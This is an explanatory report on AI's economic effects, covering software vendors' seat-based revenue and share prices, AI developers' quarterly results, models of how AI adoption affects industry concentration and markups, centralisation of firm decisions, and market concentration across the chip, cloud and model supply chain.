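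Established software already holds its customers' data and enforces the rules about who may see it. An AI agent that prepares a sales meeting, for example, needs the client's history but should not show one salesperson another's commission. A newcomer would have to copy those rules without mistakes and move years of records while the customer's business kept running.

Writing a program is also only a small part of what customers pay for. Someone has to update a payroll program when tax rules change, repair it when it fails and take responsibility when employees are paid the wrong amount. A software company spreads that work over thousands of customers, and its contract makes it liable to each of them, though often only up to a fixed sum. A company that builds its own program has no supplier to claim against. Plug-ins also leave some of this burden with the customer. Anthropic's *Use plugins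 in Cowork* warns that plug-ins can include programs with the same permissions as any other software on the computer, and tells users to install only plug-ins from sources they trust.

These are strong reasons to expect big companies to keep their main software systems, but much weaker reasons to expect them to keep paying for as many users. The insurer in the example could stay with the same supplier for another twenty years and still need only 600 seats.

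Many software companies are cooperating with the model makers. Their shares recovered somewhat in late February when Anthropic formed partnerships with several of them, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. Salesforce now connects its sales software to Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and, since December, ChatGPT. This keeps its records useful to customers who prefer to work through a chatbot, but also makes working that way easier.

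### Share prices after February

Software shares reached their low point in April and then rose quickly. By October 13 a fund of software companies was 41% above that low, as Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, reported. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, attributed the recovery to a sharp rise in expected earnings, which several analysts took as a sign that the fears had been largely overstated. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, had already called the sell-off a misguided panic in August. (SaaS, or software as a service, means software that customers rent over the internet.)

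The recovery is only weak evidence against the prediction of a quick collapse. *Momentum, leveraged trading keep software stocks on roller coaster* (Carew and McGee, 2026) reports that investors blamed these trading strategies for exaggerating the swings in software shares. If such trading made the fall too steep, it may also have made the rise too steep.

Industry averages hide large differences between companies. Salesforce's shares were still down about 27% for the year in early December, while security companies did much better. Investors had first seen AI as a threat to security companies, but MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) describes how they changed their minds after Anthropic released its Mythos model and customers' need for protection became obvious. A model that is superhuman at finding software flaws can therefore increase demand for some kinds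 of software.

Falling loan prices can hurt a company even when investors have misjudged its prospects. In the four weeks to early February, more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies fell to prices that signal a serious risk of default, according to Ford and Reinicke. A company whose loans have fallen this far pays more to borrow, so it has less to spend on the AI products that might keep it in business.

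### Revenue, profits and takeovers

Business results are better evidence than share prices, though they arrive later. The table shows revenue for the three months to the end of October for Salesforce and Snowflake, the latest reported quarter for C3.ai, and the three months to the end of September for Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures for the first three companies come from 刘. Anthropic's come from its stock market filing, as summarised in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026), and OpenAI's come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

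| Company | Main product | Quarterly revenue | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Software for sales and customer records | $11.63 billion | +13% |
| Snowflake | Data storage and analysis | $1.74 billion | +43% |
| C3.ai | AI applications for businesses | $0.05 billion | −29% |
| Anthropic | Models and agents | $16.96 billion | 12 times as much |
| OpenAI | Models and agents | $10 billion | almost 3 times as much |

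Salesforce is the best test of the prediction about seats, and so far its results rule out a collapse but not a slow decline. About $470 million of its revenue came from Informatica, a data company it had bought. Without Informatica, Salesforce's revenue grew by about 9%. The company expects growth of 8% to 10% in the next quarter. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that this forecast was lower than analysts had hoped for and that the shares fell more than 10% after the announcement.

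Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, called its seats "durable", but we cannot tell from revenue alone whether he is right. A company can sell fewer seats and still grow by raising prices or selling the remaining users more products. Salesforce has also been signing longer contracts, so a customer that cuts staff this year may keep paying for unused seats until its contract ends. Most customers have not cut staff on the scale of the insurer in the example, since the job losses that researchers have tentatively linked to AI are mainly among young workers, including software developers.

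Snowflake charges mainly for the computing and storage its customers use, so it earns more when agents run more queries. Sales of its main product rose 45%, which supports the prediction that sellers who charge by use will gain from agents. The prediction of thinner margins also holds, but only mildly: the product's gross margin fell from 76% to 72.6%, partly because AI work is less profitable. Gross profit on the product still grew by about 39%.

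C3.ai sold AI applications to businesses long before the current boom. It has now withdrawn its forecast for the year and folded those applications into a tool that customers use to build their own. This fits the prediction that customers will build software they used to buy, but C3.ai is tiny, with less than half a per cent of Salesforce's revenue, and its decline could have other causes.

New entrants have not displaced Salesforce, which has bought some of them. In 2026 it paid $3.6 billion for Fin, a customer service start-up, and agreed to pay about $5.6 billion for the marketing company Braze and $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. The three prices add up to slightly more than Salesforce's revenue for three months. The purchases show that an established company can afford to buy potential rivals, and also that Salesforce thought it needed products it had not built.

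The model makers' growth strongly supports the prediction that they can sell to businesses directly. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. Its quarterly revenue grew by $15.6 billion over the same period, more than Salesforce's total quarterly revenue. Little of that growth can have been taken from Salesforce or Snowflake, whose sales also grew. Some of the revenue comes from software companies that pay to use the models in their own products.

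Growth at that pace may not last, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Its widely quoted annualized revenue of $81 billion is the last 28 days of usage fees multiplied by 13, plus a year of subscriptions at the current monthly level. Four times its actual revenue for the September quarter would be $68 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

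Neither company has turned its sales into steady profits. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the September quarter after a profit in the previous one. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, described OpenAI as still far from profitable. OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively. For now, customers are getting a good part of the benefit, as one would expect while model makers compete for them.

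Investors are betting that the profits will come. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Combs put its value at $1.5 trillion (*Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). Control of the company is much more concentrated than its ownership. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power the industry had concentrated (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026).

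### Law, finance and medicine

The companies whose shares fell furthest in February included suppliers to lawyers and bankers, but no law firms or banks. Thomson Reuters, for example, sells information and software, and almost anyone may write a competing program. By contrast, only a licensed lawyer may represent a client in court, and only a licensed clinician may prescribe most medicines. To sell those services directly, an AI company would need a change in the law or a licensed professional willing to sign off on the work.

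Much professional work needs no licence, however, and for that work the software case is a reasonable guide. Vasant Dhar, who studies AI at New York University, told Zahn that basic legal work such as reviewing standard contracts was an easy target. Law firms that bill by the hour have a similar problem to software companies that charge per user. If an agent cuts a ten-hour review to three hours, a firm charging $400 an hour earns $1,200 instead of $4,000, unless it switches to a fixed fee. The client may still want a lawyer who is insured against mistakes, and that lawyer can charge for taking the risk.

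Finance is somewhere between software and medicine. Analysts build spreadsheets and presentations that no regulator has to approve, and Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for finance* (2026) announced five more plug-ins for such work in late February. But auditors who sign a company's accounts have legal duties that a plug-in cannot take over. Medicine differs from software even more, because a wrong answer can injure a patient and hospitals have to satisfy regulators and insurers before they change how they treat people. Ten months of software results give almost no indication of how fast treatment will change. They are more useful for predicting which parts of a hospital will change first, such as billing and scheduling, where the work resembles an insurer's.

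## Large and small firms: does AI use concentrate industries?

Most firms, such as insurers, builders, retailers and manufacturers, don't develop AI or compete with it, but they can use it to do their existing work more cheaply. If the largest of them gain the most, their industries will become more concentrated. Korinek and colleagues' economic model cannot show this because it assumes perfect competition, but *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) presents a model that can. The three economists predict that AI use first concentrates industries and then makes them less concentrated once enough small firms use it. They put the turning point at about 15% of firms using AI, a level the United States appears to have passed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published the paper in August 2026, and the economists still label it an incomplete draft.

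### How a fixed cost favours large firms at first

A firm that wants to use AI has to reorganise its work, secure its data and train its staff. Much of this costs about the same whether the AI handles a thousand invoices or a million, so large firms usually adopt AI before small ones. When AI becomes cheaper or better, firms that already use it can use more of it, cut their costs further and win customers. Some smaller firms also start to find AI worth the fixed cost and win some of those customers back.

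Suppose an industry has ten firms. The largest has sales of $40 million, which is 40% of the market, three have $10 million each and six have $5 million each. AI saves a firm some percentage of its sales, but costs any firm that uses it $1 million a year. A firm adopts AI if it would save more than $1 million a year, and its sales then grow by twice the percentage it saves.

| Saving from AI, as a share of sales | Firms using AI | Largest firm's market share | Its share if no other firm could use AI |
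|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 10 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5% | 1 of 10 | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| 8% | 1 of 10 | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| 12% | 4 of 10 | 42.5% | 45.3% |
| 25% | 10 of 10 | 40.0% | 50.0% |

At a saving of 8%, a medium-sized firm would save only $0.8 million, so it doesn't adopt AI and the largest firm's lead grows. At 12% it would save $1.2 million, and all three medium-sized firms adopt. The largest firm then loses more to the new adopters than it gains from better AI. Its share returns to where it started, so in this example widespread adoption only undoes the concentration that AI caused.

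A falling fixed cost has a similar effect. If the saving stays at 8%, the largest firm adopts AI once the cost drops below $3.2 million, the medium-sized firms below $0.8 million and the small ones below $0.4 million. The largest firm's share rises from 40% to 43.6% when it adopts AI, falls to 41.7% when the medium-sized firms do, and returns to 40% when the small ones do.

Firooz and colleagues work with a whole range of firms and measure concentration by the sales share of the largest 10%. Their result survives when firms can improve the AI with their own data, which gives large firms an extra advantage because they have more of it. They also assume that customers of large firms are less sensitive to price, so that large firms charge higher markups:

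Markup = e / (e − 1), where e = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

Here q is the firm's output relative to a typical firm's, and e is the percentage of sales it would lose if it raised its price by 1%. The markup is 1.16 for a typical firm (q = 1) and 1.32 for a firm with ten times the output (q = 10).

### AI hiring and market shares since 2010

Nobody recorded which American firms were using AI in 2010, so Firooz and colleagues estimate it from job advertisements. They calculate the share of each firm's postings that list AI skills, using a database that covers 60–70% of all US postings. The national share rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to more than 2.5% in 2025. They then group publicly traded firms into narrow industries of at least five firms each (88 industries for 2010–2018 and 86 for 2019–2025) and compare each industry's growth in AI hiring with its change in concentration.

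The table shows the additional rise in concentration and markups in industries where AI hiring grew one standard deviation faster. A standard deviation measures how much industries typically differ. The comparison adjusts for broad sector and for each industry's initial sales, employment and wages.

| Difference associated with faster AI hiring | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's market share | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
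| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

The link between AI hiring and industry concentration was strong before 2019 and then nearly disappeared, while markups kept rising with AI hiring. Firooz and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Industries that hired many AI specialists may have been consolidating for other reasons, and the later period includes the pandemic.

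The drop from eight points to nearly zero probably overstates the change. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), used employees' résumés to measure AI investment from 2010 to 2018 in 275 industries outside the technology sector. The top firm's share rose by only 1.4 to 2.2 points more in industries where AI investment grew one standard deviation faster. Firooz and colleagues' estimate for 2019–2025 has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so it rules out an effect of eight points but not one this small. They also report results for about twice as many industries, including those with fewer than five firms. In that larger sample, the early link between AI and the top firm's share falls to 5.6 points, and the early link with markups disappears.

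Job advertisements have also become a worse guide to who uses AI. In 2015, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire someone to build it, but today a law firm can buy a subscription without advertising any AI jobs. This change alone would weaken the measured link. The search terms for generative AI, which ChatGPT suggested, include "Transformers" and "Palm", which might also match advertisements for electricians or for jobs in Palm Beach. The sales data cover only listed firms, so they leave out most small businesses. The weaker link could mean that small firms caught up, but these data cannot confirm it.

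Babina and colleagues found that firms investing more in AI grew faster, with sales about 20% higher for each standard deviation of extra investment. The gains were concentrated among firms that were already large. The growth came from new and improved products, with no sign of lower costs or higher productivity. The newer model assumes that AI makes production cheaper, so the early data may reflect a different use of AI.

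### Why markups can rise while concentration falls

In the model, cheaper AI raises the average markup at every level of adoption, even after concentration has begun to fall. Suppose a firm's cost per unit falls from $10 to $8 and it cuts its price from $12 to $10. Customers pay less, but the markup rises from 1.2 to 1.25, and the owners keep a larger share of each sale. If adoption spreads because the fixed cost of using AI falls, markups eventually decline as smaller firms gain customers. Firooz and colleagues infer from the data that cheaper AI has been the main cause of adoption so far.

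Some studies measure markups by comparing sales with the cost of goods sold, which usually excludes the cost of research and much office work. A manufacturer that replaces factory workers with software developed by its research department could therefore show a higher markup without gaining any power over its customers.

Concentration and markups also move in opposite directions in their policy experiment. Subsidizing firms that use AI by about 3% of their revenue would lead more small firms to use it and reduce concentration, but it would also raise the average markup. They calculate that households would still benefit by the equivalent of 0.35% more consumption, because higher output outweighs the higher markups. A government would find it hard to defend such a subsidy, since much of the money would go to large firms that already charge high markups.

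### Has the United States passed the turning point?

Firooz and colleagues compare the model's peak, at 15% adoption, with an actual adoption rate of 18%. The 18% comes from a Census Bureau survey for November 2025 to January 2026, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses. But when Firooz and colleagues fitted the model to the US economy, it produced an adoption rate of only 15.2%. The modelled US economy is therefore at the peak rather than past it, and slightly different assumptions could move it to either side.

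By December 2026, adoption had risen to 25.0% of US businesses, and 28.2% expected to use AI within six months, according to Census figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both the 18% and the 25% come from the broader question that the Census Bureau introduced in November 2025, which covers AI in any business function, not just in producing goods or services. On this measure, US adoption is now well above 15%.

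Small firms must account for most of the increase. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Even if every larger firm had newly adopted AI, the national rate would have risen by only five percentage points, and it rose by seven. Most of the growth among the smallest firms probably came after the spring. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant increase among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and early May. Lichtenberg reports that growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

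Large firms are still much more likely to use AI than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts Census data up to October, with adoption at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Part of this gap arises because a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of using AI for work, 4% of firms with four employees would have a user, compared with 92% of firms with 250. Allen therefore warns that we can't tell from adoption rates alone whether large or small firms gain more.

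Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. Allen cites estimates for November 2025 that 41% of workers used generative AI at work and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. Only the Census rate is comparable with the model's 15%.

A more serious difficulty is that adoption means much more in the model than in a survey. A firm in the model pays the fixed cost and immediately becomes more productive, while a real firm can report using AI because one employee wrote a product description with a chatbot. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. If only firms with a noticeable effect count as adopters, the adoption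 rate early this year was closer to 10%, which is below the turning point. In that case the model predicts that further adoption will concentrate industries for some time yet.

The timing of the evidence also fits the model poorly. According to Allen, adoption on the older, narrower Census question was still below 10% in September 2025. Under the model, AI should therefore have been concentrating industries during almost all of 2019–2025, but the link between AI use and concentration faded in those years. The model's best defence is that some industries may have passed the turning point much earlier, since 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI in May but only about 14% of retailers did. To test this, researchers would have to compare industries at different levels of adoption.

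### From AI tools to superhuman agents

The model describes AI that specialists operate. Firms spend 70% of their combined AI and specialist budget on the specialists. A superhuman agent that works with little help could reverse those proportions, so small firms could use AI without hiring specialists. This would lower the fixed cost of using AI, and the model's logic suggests that small firms would then catch up sooner.

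Agents also greatly increase how much AI a firm can use after adopting it. People have to read a chatbot's answers, which limits how many a firm can use. An insurer with ten million claims can run thousands of agents at once, while a local broker may have enough work for three, yet each counts as one adopter. If the gain from AI grows faster than a firm's size, large firms could keep pulling ahead even when every firm uses it.

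In the model, every firm also has access to the same AI on the same terms. Under restricted access, approved firms may gain customers before others catch up. The model leaves out this head start because it compares settled states of the economy, not the transition between them. New AI developers can also enter the market freely in the model, so it excludes much of the power that a few dominant suppliers might have over their customers.

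Its estimate of how readily AI replaces labour uses data from 2010–2025, when the relative price of graphics chips fell about 43-fold and the AI share of job postings rose about fivefold. For most of that period, no AI agent could do a day's office work. Fixed costs will probably still matter when firms use superhuman agents, but there is no good reason to expect the turning point to stay at 15%.

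The model also fixes the number of firms that use AI or could use it, so no start-up enters, no firm closes and none buys a competitor. This is a major omission if AI makes it easier to run a very large company.

### Local knowledge and central control

Companies leave many decisions to local staff because headquarters doesn't know enough to make them well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very capable AI would weaken this reason for delegating. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words. A café manager may know from experience what the neighbourhood likes, but could not write all of it down for a planner or a chain's head office.

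Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a chain whose managers own their cafés with one whose headquarters owns them all. A manager who owns her café can still profit from knowing the neighbourhood if she leaves the chain, so she has more reason to learn about it. A headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate their purchases, staff and stock. But as long as the local knowledge exists only in the managers' heads, owning the equipment gives headquarters no additional value, and local ownership works better.

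AI could change this by collecting the knowledge, for example from sales records, conversations with customers and recordings of skilled employees at work. It could also analyse far more of it than the people at headquarters can. In a simplified version of the model where all the cafés are alike, central ownership is sure to create more value if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is how many times as valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that remains when she works alone. With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can process information from only two cafés, coordination has to make extra effort 6.2 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process information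 from all ten, 1.24 times is enough.

However, managers can use AI too. If an independent café has an agent that negotiates with suppliers and plans advertising, it has less need for a chain, so α rises. At an α of 0.8, coordination would have to make effort almost twice as valuable, even if headquarters had unlimited processing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local firms, but they expect central control to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another. That seems plausible for an airline's timetable, but much less so for a hairdresser.

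They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their best examples involve older technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Computers probably contributed to that decline, but cheap imports and other advantages of large chains may have contributed too.

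There is little evidence from AI itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an experiment in which Anthropic let a model make the key decisions for a small shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. The link between AI hiring and concentration has been weak since 2019, which does not support their prediction so far, although they are writing about AI that can do all human cognitive work.

Central control within companies can also increase without changing concentration statistics. A chain of 500 cafés counts as one firm whether its managers choose the menu or follow instructions from an AI system at headquarters. Managers who only follow instructions have less reason to learn the business, so it would be harder to give decisions back to them later. Concentration does rise when chains buy independent competitors. In the United States, purchases that add a firm to a company already owned by private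 equity grew from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. They have taken place in trades from opticians to car washes. If AI made 1,000 opticians as easy to manage as ten, such purchases would become more attractive.

### What could keep decisions local

Some knowledge may remain hard to collect. People still read faces and voices well, and a doctor may recognise a rare condition that hardly appears in the data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as models learn from fewer examples. They also think local decisions may work better when conditions change too fast for central plans, so the move towards central control could pause or reverse for a while.

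Some decisions would stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI. A trading program placed next to an exchange reacts faster than one in another city, and a Mars rover cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Separate agents may also need authority to act in situations their instructions do not cover. But most office decisions can wait a few seconds for an answer from headquarters.

Law and public preferences could offer stronger protection. Governments can block mergers, require companies to let customers move their data to a competitor, or require a licensed professional to make certain decisions. Many people also want a human judge or therapist even if a machine performs better. But merger control applies only to deals between companies, so it can stop a chain from buying the last independent optician in town but not from taking decisions away from the opticians it already employs.

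## The AI supply chain: chips, cloud computing and models

An independent optician and a national chain that both use AI agents probably depend on the same suppliers, even though they may compete with each other. An agent needs a model, which runs in a data centre on chips that very few companies can design or make. In 2026 the layers of this supply chain that produce chips are the most concentrated. Model developers get most of the public attention but face far more competition.

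### How concentrated each layer is

US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. Because the index is the sum of squared market shares, one firm with more than 42.4% of a market is enough to push it over that threshold. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market alone takes the index to almost four times the threshold. A high index is not illegal and matters mainly when two firms want to merge. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger raising the index by more than 100 points would harm competition.

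Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured most of the other layers on the same scale. The table also includes Nvidia and the ownership of AI computing power, with the index calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
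| AI chip design, by value | Nvidia, 83% | at least 6,889 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing, by revenue | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Google, 25% | at least 1,240 |
| Use of frontier models on one platform | Top firm, 19% | 1,149 |

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs. Even Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, relies on other companies to make its chips and cannot easily replace TSMC.

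Nvidia's share would be lower if measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Google's own chips at the price Google pays its suppliers, but Nvidia's at the much higher price its customers pay. If Nvidia supplied 60 of every 100 equally powerful chips at $40,000 each, and Google had the other 40 made for $15,000 each, Nvidia would have 60% of the computing power but 80% of the value. Measured by computing power, the index would be 5,200, still far above the threshold.

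Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over two thirds of the world's AI computing power, a figure that seems too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 25% of the total. An article on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for Microsoft and Amazon as roughly 3.5 million and 2.5 million, which brings the three companies' share to about 55%. Epoch AI calculated a share of 71% for these three plus Meta and Oracle, up from 63% in early 2024.

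The low index for models needs more caution. Akimitsu took it from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, so it attracts people who shop around and leaves out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The market looks more concentrated when measured by revenue. Anthropic earned about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the September quarter, which alone would put the index above 1,800 unless all other model developers together sold more than $19 billion. Models are probably less concentrated than chips, but more concentrated than the OpenRouter data suggest.

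Profits are a better sign of economic power than market shares, and Nvidia earns far more than its customers who develop models. In the quarter to October 25, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, with a gross margin of 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, customers paid about four times what the products cost to supply, though some of the difference has to cover research. Anthropic made an operating loss in almost the same period.

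### Why there are so few suppliers

Akimitsu considers *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, the most rigorous study of why model development tends to concentrate in a few firms. It points to economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and skilled staff. Economies of scope arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can review contracts and write code, so a firm that makes only legal models has to compete with a developer that spreads the high cost of training over both uses. Users' data can add to the advantage, because the developer of a popular agent collects more examples of what works, which help it improve the agent and attract more users.

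Training costs are also rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026). Suppose developers together have $100 billion a year left for training after other costs, and each needs $10 billion to stay at the frontier. The market can then support ten developers. If a year later they have $200 billion but each needs $35 billion, it can support only five.

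Packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on chip components in two years. A customer that can pay for next year's memory in advance leaves less for everyone else. Limited access to electricity similarly favours companies that already have sites with power, an advantage that rivals cannot quickly overcome with money alone. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with less than two in 2008, and local voters have begun to restrict new data centres.

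In March 2026, TheCCPress' *Nvidia holds 92% AI data center share amid $700B buildout* reported that large technology companies were committing roughly $700 billion to AI infrastructure. IDC (2026), a market research company, put US spending on such infrastructure at $67.9 billion in the first quarter. This was 75.7% of the world total, which implies about $90 billion worldwide. Almost all of it went on servers.

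Few model developers can afford to build at this scale, so most rent computing power. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Google and Amazon. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Google is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and competitor. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevétel* (2026).

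Such ties can lower prices as well as raise them. Suppose a service costs $20 to provide, nobody would pay more than $100, and each $1 price increase loses one customer. Competing firms would charge $20 and serve 80 customers. A single monopolist would charge $60 and serve 40. If one monopolist made the model and another sold the service built on it, each would add its own markup, and the final price would be $80, with only 20 customers. A merger would bring the price back to $60. But the merged firm could also refuse to sell its model to competing services, which might be worse for customers in the long run.

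### What market power does to everyone else

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, compare an economy in which many firms supply AI with one in which a monopolist does. AI can replace some workers, such as routine coders and legal clerks. Others, such as engineers and researchers, are needed to build AI but are also useful elsewhere. In the simplest version, with equal numbers of both, the economy's output is

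Output = √((1 + A × b) × (1 − b))

The fraction of engineers who build AI is b, and A is how much replaceable work the AI built by one engineer can do. At A = 1, AI is only just worth using. Competition leads to the b that maximizes output. A monopolist chooses a smaller b, because scarce AI sells at a higher price. The table shows who gets the income when output without AI is 100.

| | Replaceable workers | Engineers | AI supplier's profit | Total |
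|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A = 4, competition | 25 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| A = 4, monopoly | 35 | 72 | 12 | 119 |
| A = 9, competition | 17 | 150 | 0 | 167 |
| A = 9, monopoly | 27 | 93 | 29 | 149 |

At A = 4, the monopolist supplies less than half as much AI as competing firms would. Replaceable workers lose less because firms still need more of them, but the economy also gains less. With competition, a government could tax the engineers, restore the replaceable workers' full income and still have 25 left to share, compared with 19 under a monopoly.

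Taxing only the monopolist would not at first raise enough to compensate replaceable workers. At A = 4, its entire profit is 12, while those workers have lost 15. At A = 9, the profit is 29 and the loss is 23. Jackson and Kanik find that profit overtakes the loss at an A of about 5.9, so a fund that relied on AI profits alone could cover workers' losses only once AI had become quite productive. Their model does not address whether the prospect of monopoly profits would make companies develop AI faster, which could offset some of the lost output.

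*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys its AI from a foreign supplier. In the model, a monopoly does not protect displaced workers. Suppose an insurer's staff can process a claim for $10 and AI can do it for $2. If the supplier charges $9, the insurer still switches to AI and the staff still lose their jobs. Customers save at most $1 per claim instead of $8, and the other $7 goes abroad. The displaced workers then have lower wages, while the prices they pay have hardly fallen.

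The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about how firms adopt AI. Jackson and Kanik let firms mix AI and workers in any proportion, so a slightly higher price for AI saves some jobs. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a firm either reorganises around AI or doesn't, and a small price rise does not lead it to reopen a department it has closed. Athey and Scott Morton's model seems closer to an insurer that hands all its claims to AI agents, while Jackson and Kanik's seems to better describe one that still divides claims between AI agents and staff.

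Even a foreign monopolist can charge only so much for AI. As displaced workers accept lower wages, the old way of working becomes cheaper, and the supplier has to keep its price low enough that firms don't switch back. A government could also cap the price, but Athey and Scott Morton show that capping one fee may raise another. An AI supplier can charge firms both for each use and for access. If setting up in an industry costs $1 million and access to AI adds $500,000, the same customer spending supports a third fewer firms. The country then has less choice and a more concentrated industry, even if the price per use stays low.

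### The case that models will become commodities

Manidis and Roberts expect model developers to lose their market power quickly. They argue that new frontier models become commodities within months because competitors soon offer something similar. Their essay, which ends with advice to investors, predicts that lasting profits will go to whoever controls the scarce things AI needs to be useful, such as the channels through which it reaches customers. The makers of earlier technologies did not always profit most from them either. Gutenberg went bankrupt, and the great railway fortunes went to people who never built a locomotive. Developers and cloud companies may keep spending anyway, since an investment that makes sense for each of them can still lose money for all of them combined.

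Recent evidence gives this argument considerable support. The best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the top closed models on cybersecurity in October. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter activity in July, according to Akimitsu. OpenAI has cut its prices. A short lead also makes training costs hard to recover. If a model costs $10 billion to train and rivals match it after seven months, the developer needs about $1.4 billion a month above its running costs to break even in time. If the next model costs 3.5 times as much, the developer needs $5 billion a month, while Anthropic's entire revenue is less than $6 billion a month.

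But customers have kept paying for the newest models when cheaper ones were available, as Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year shows. An older model may be good enough for sorting invoices but not for finding a flaw in a bank's software before an attacker does. The lead over open models could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. If frontier progress doubled in speed, a seven-month lag would leave open models as far behind as a 14-month lag does today.

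Free models would not make the whole chain competitive either, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. If cheap models lead people to use more AI, Nvidia and the cloud companies sell more computing power. Manidis and Roberts expect power to end up outside the model developers, but not to be spread evenly.

Prices of older models would help show whether models are becoming commodities. If they are, the price of a given ability should fall close to the cost of running it soon after an equally good open-weight model appears, and customers should move to the cheapest provider. If customers still pay a large premium a year later because their agents and data are tied to one developer, that developer has lasting market power. Profits over a model's whole life, including the cost of training it, would be better evidence than the fast revenue growth so far.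 For chips, the test is whether Nvidia keeps a gross margin near 75% as Google begins to sell its own chips to other companies. TheCCPress cites a Bank of America projection that Nvidia's share of AI data centres could fall to roughly 75% by 2030, which would still imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration of at least 5,625.

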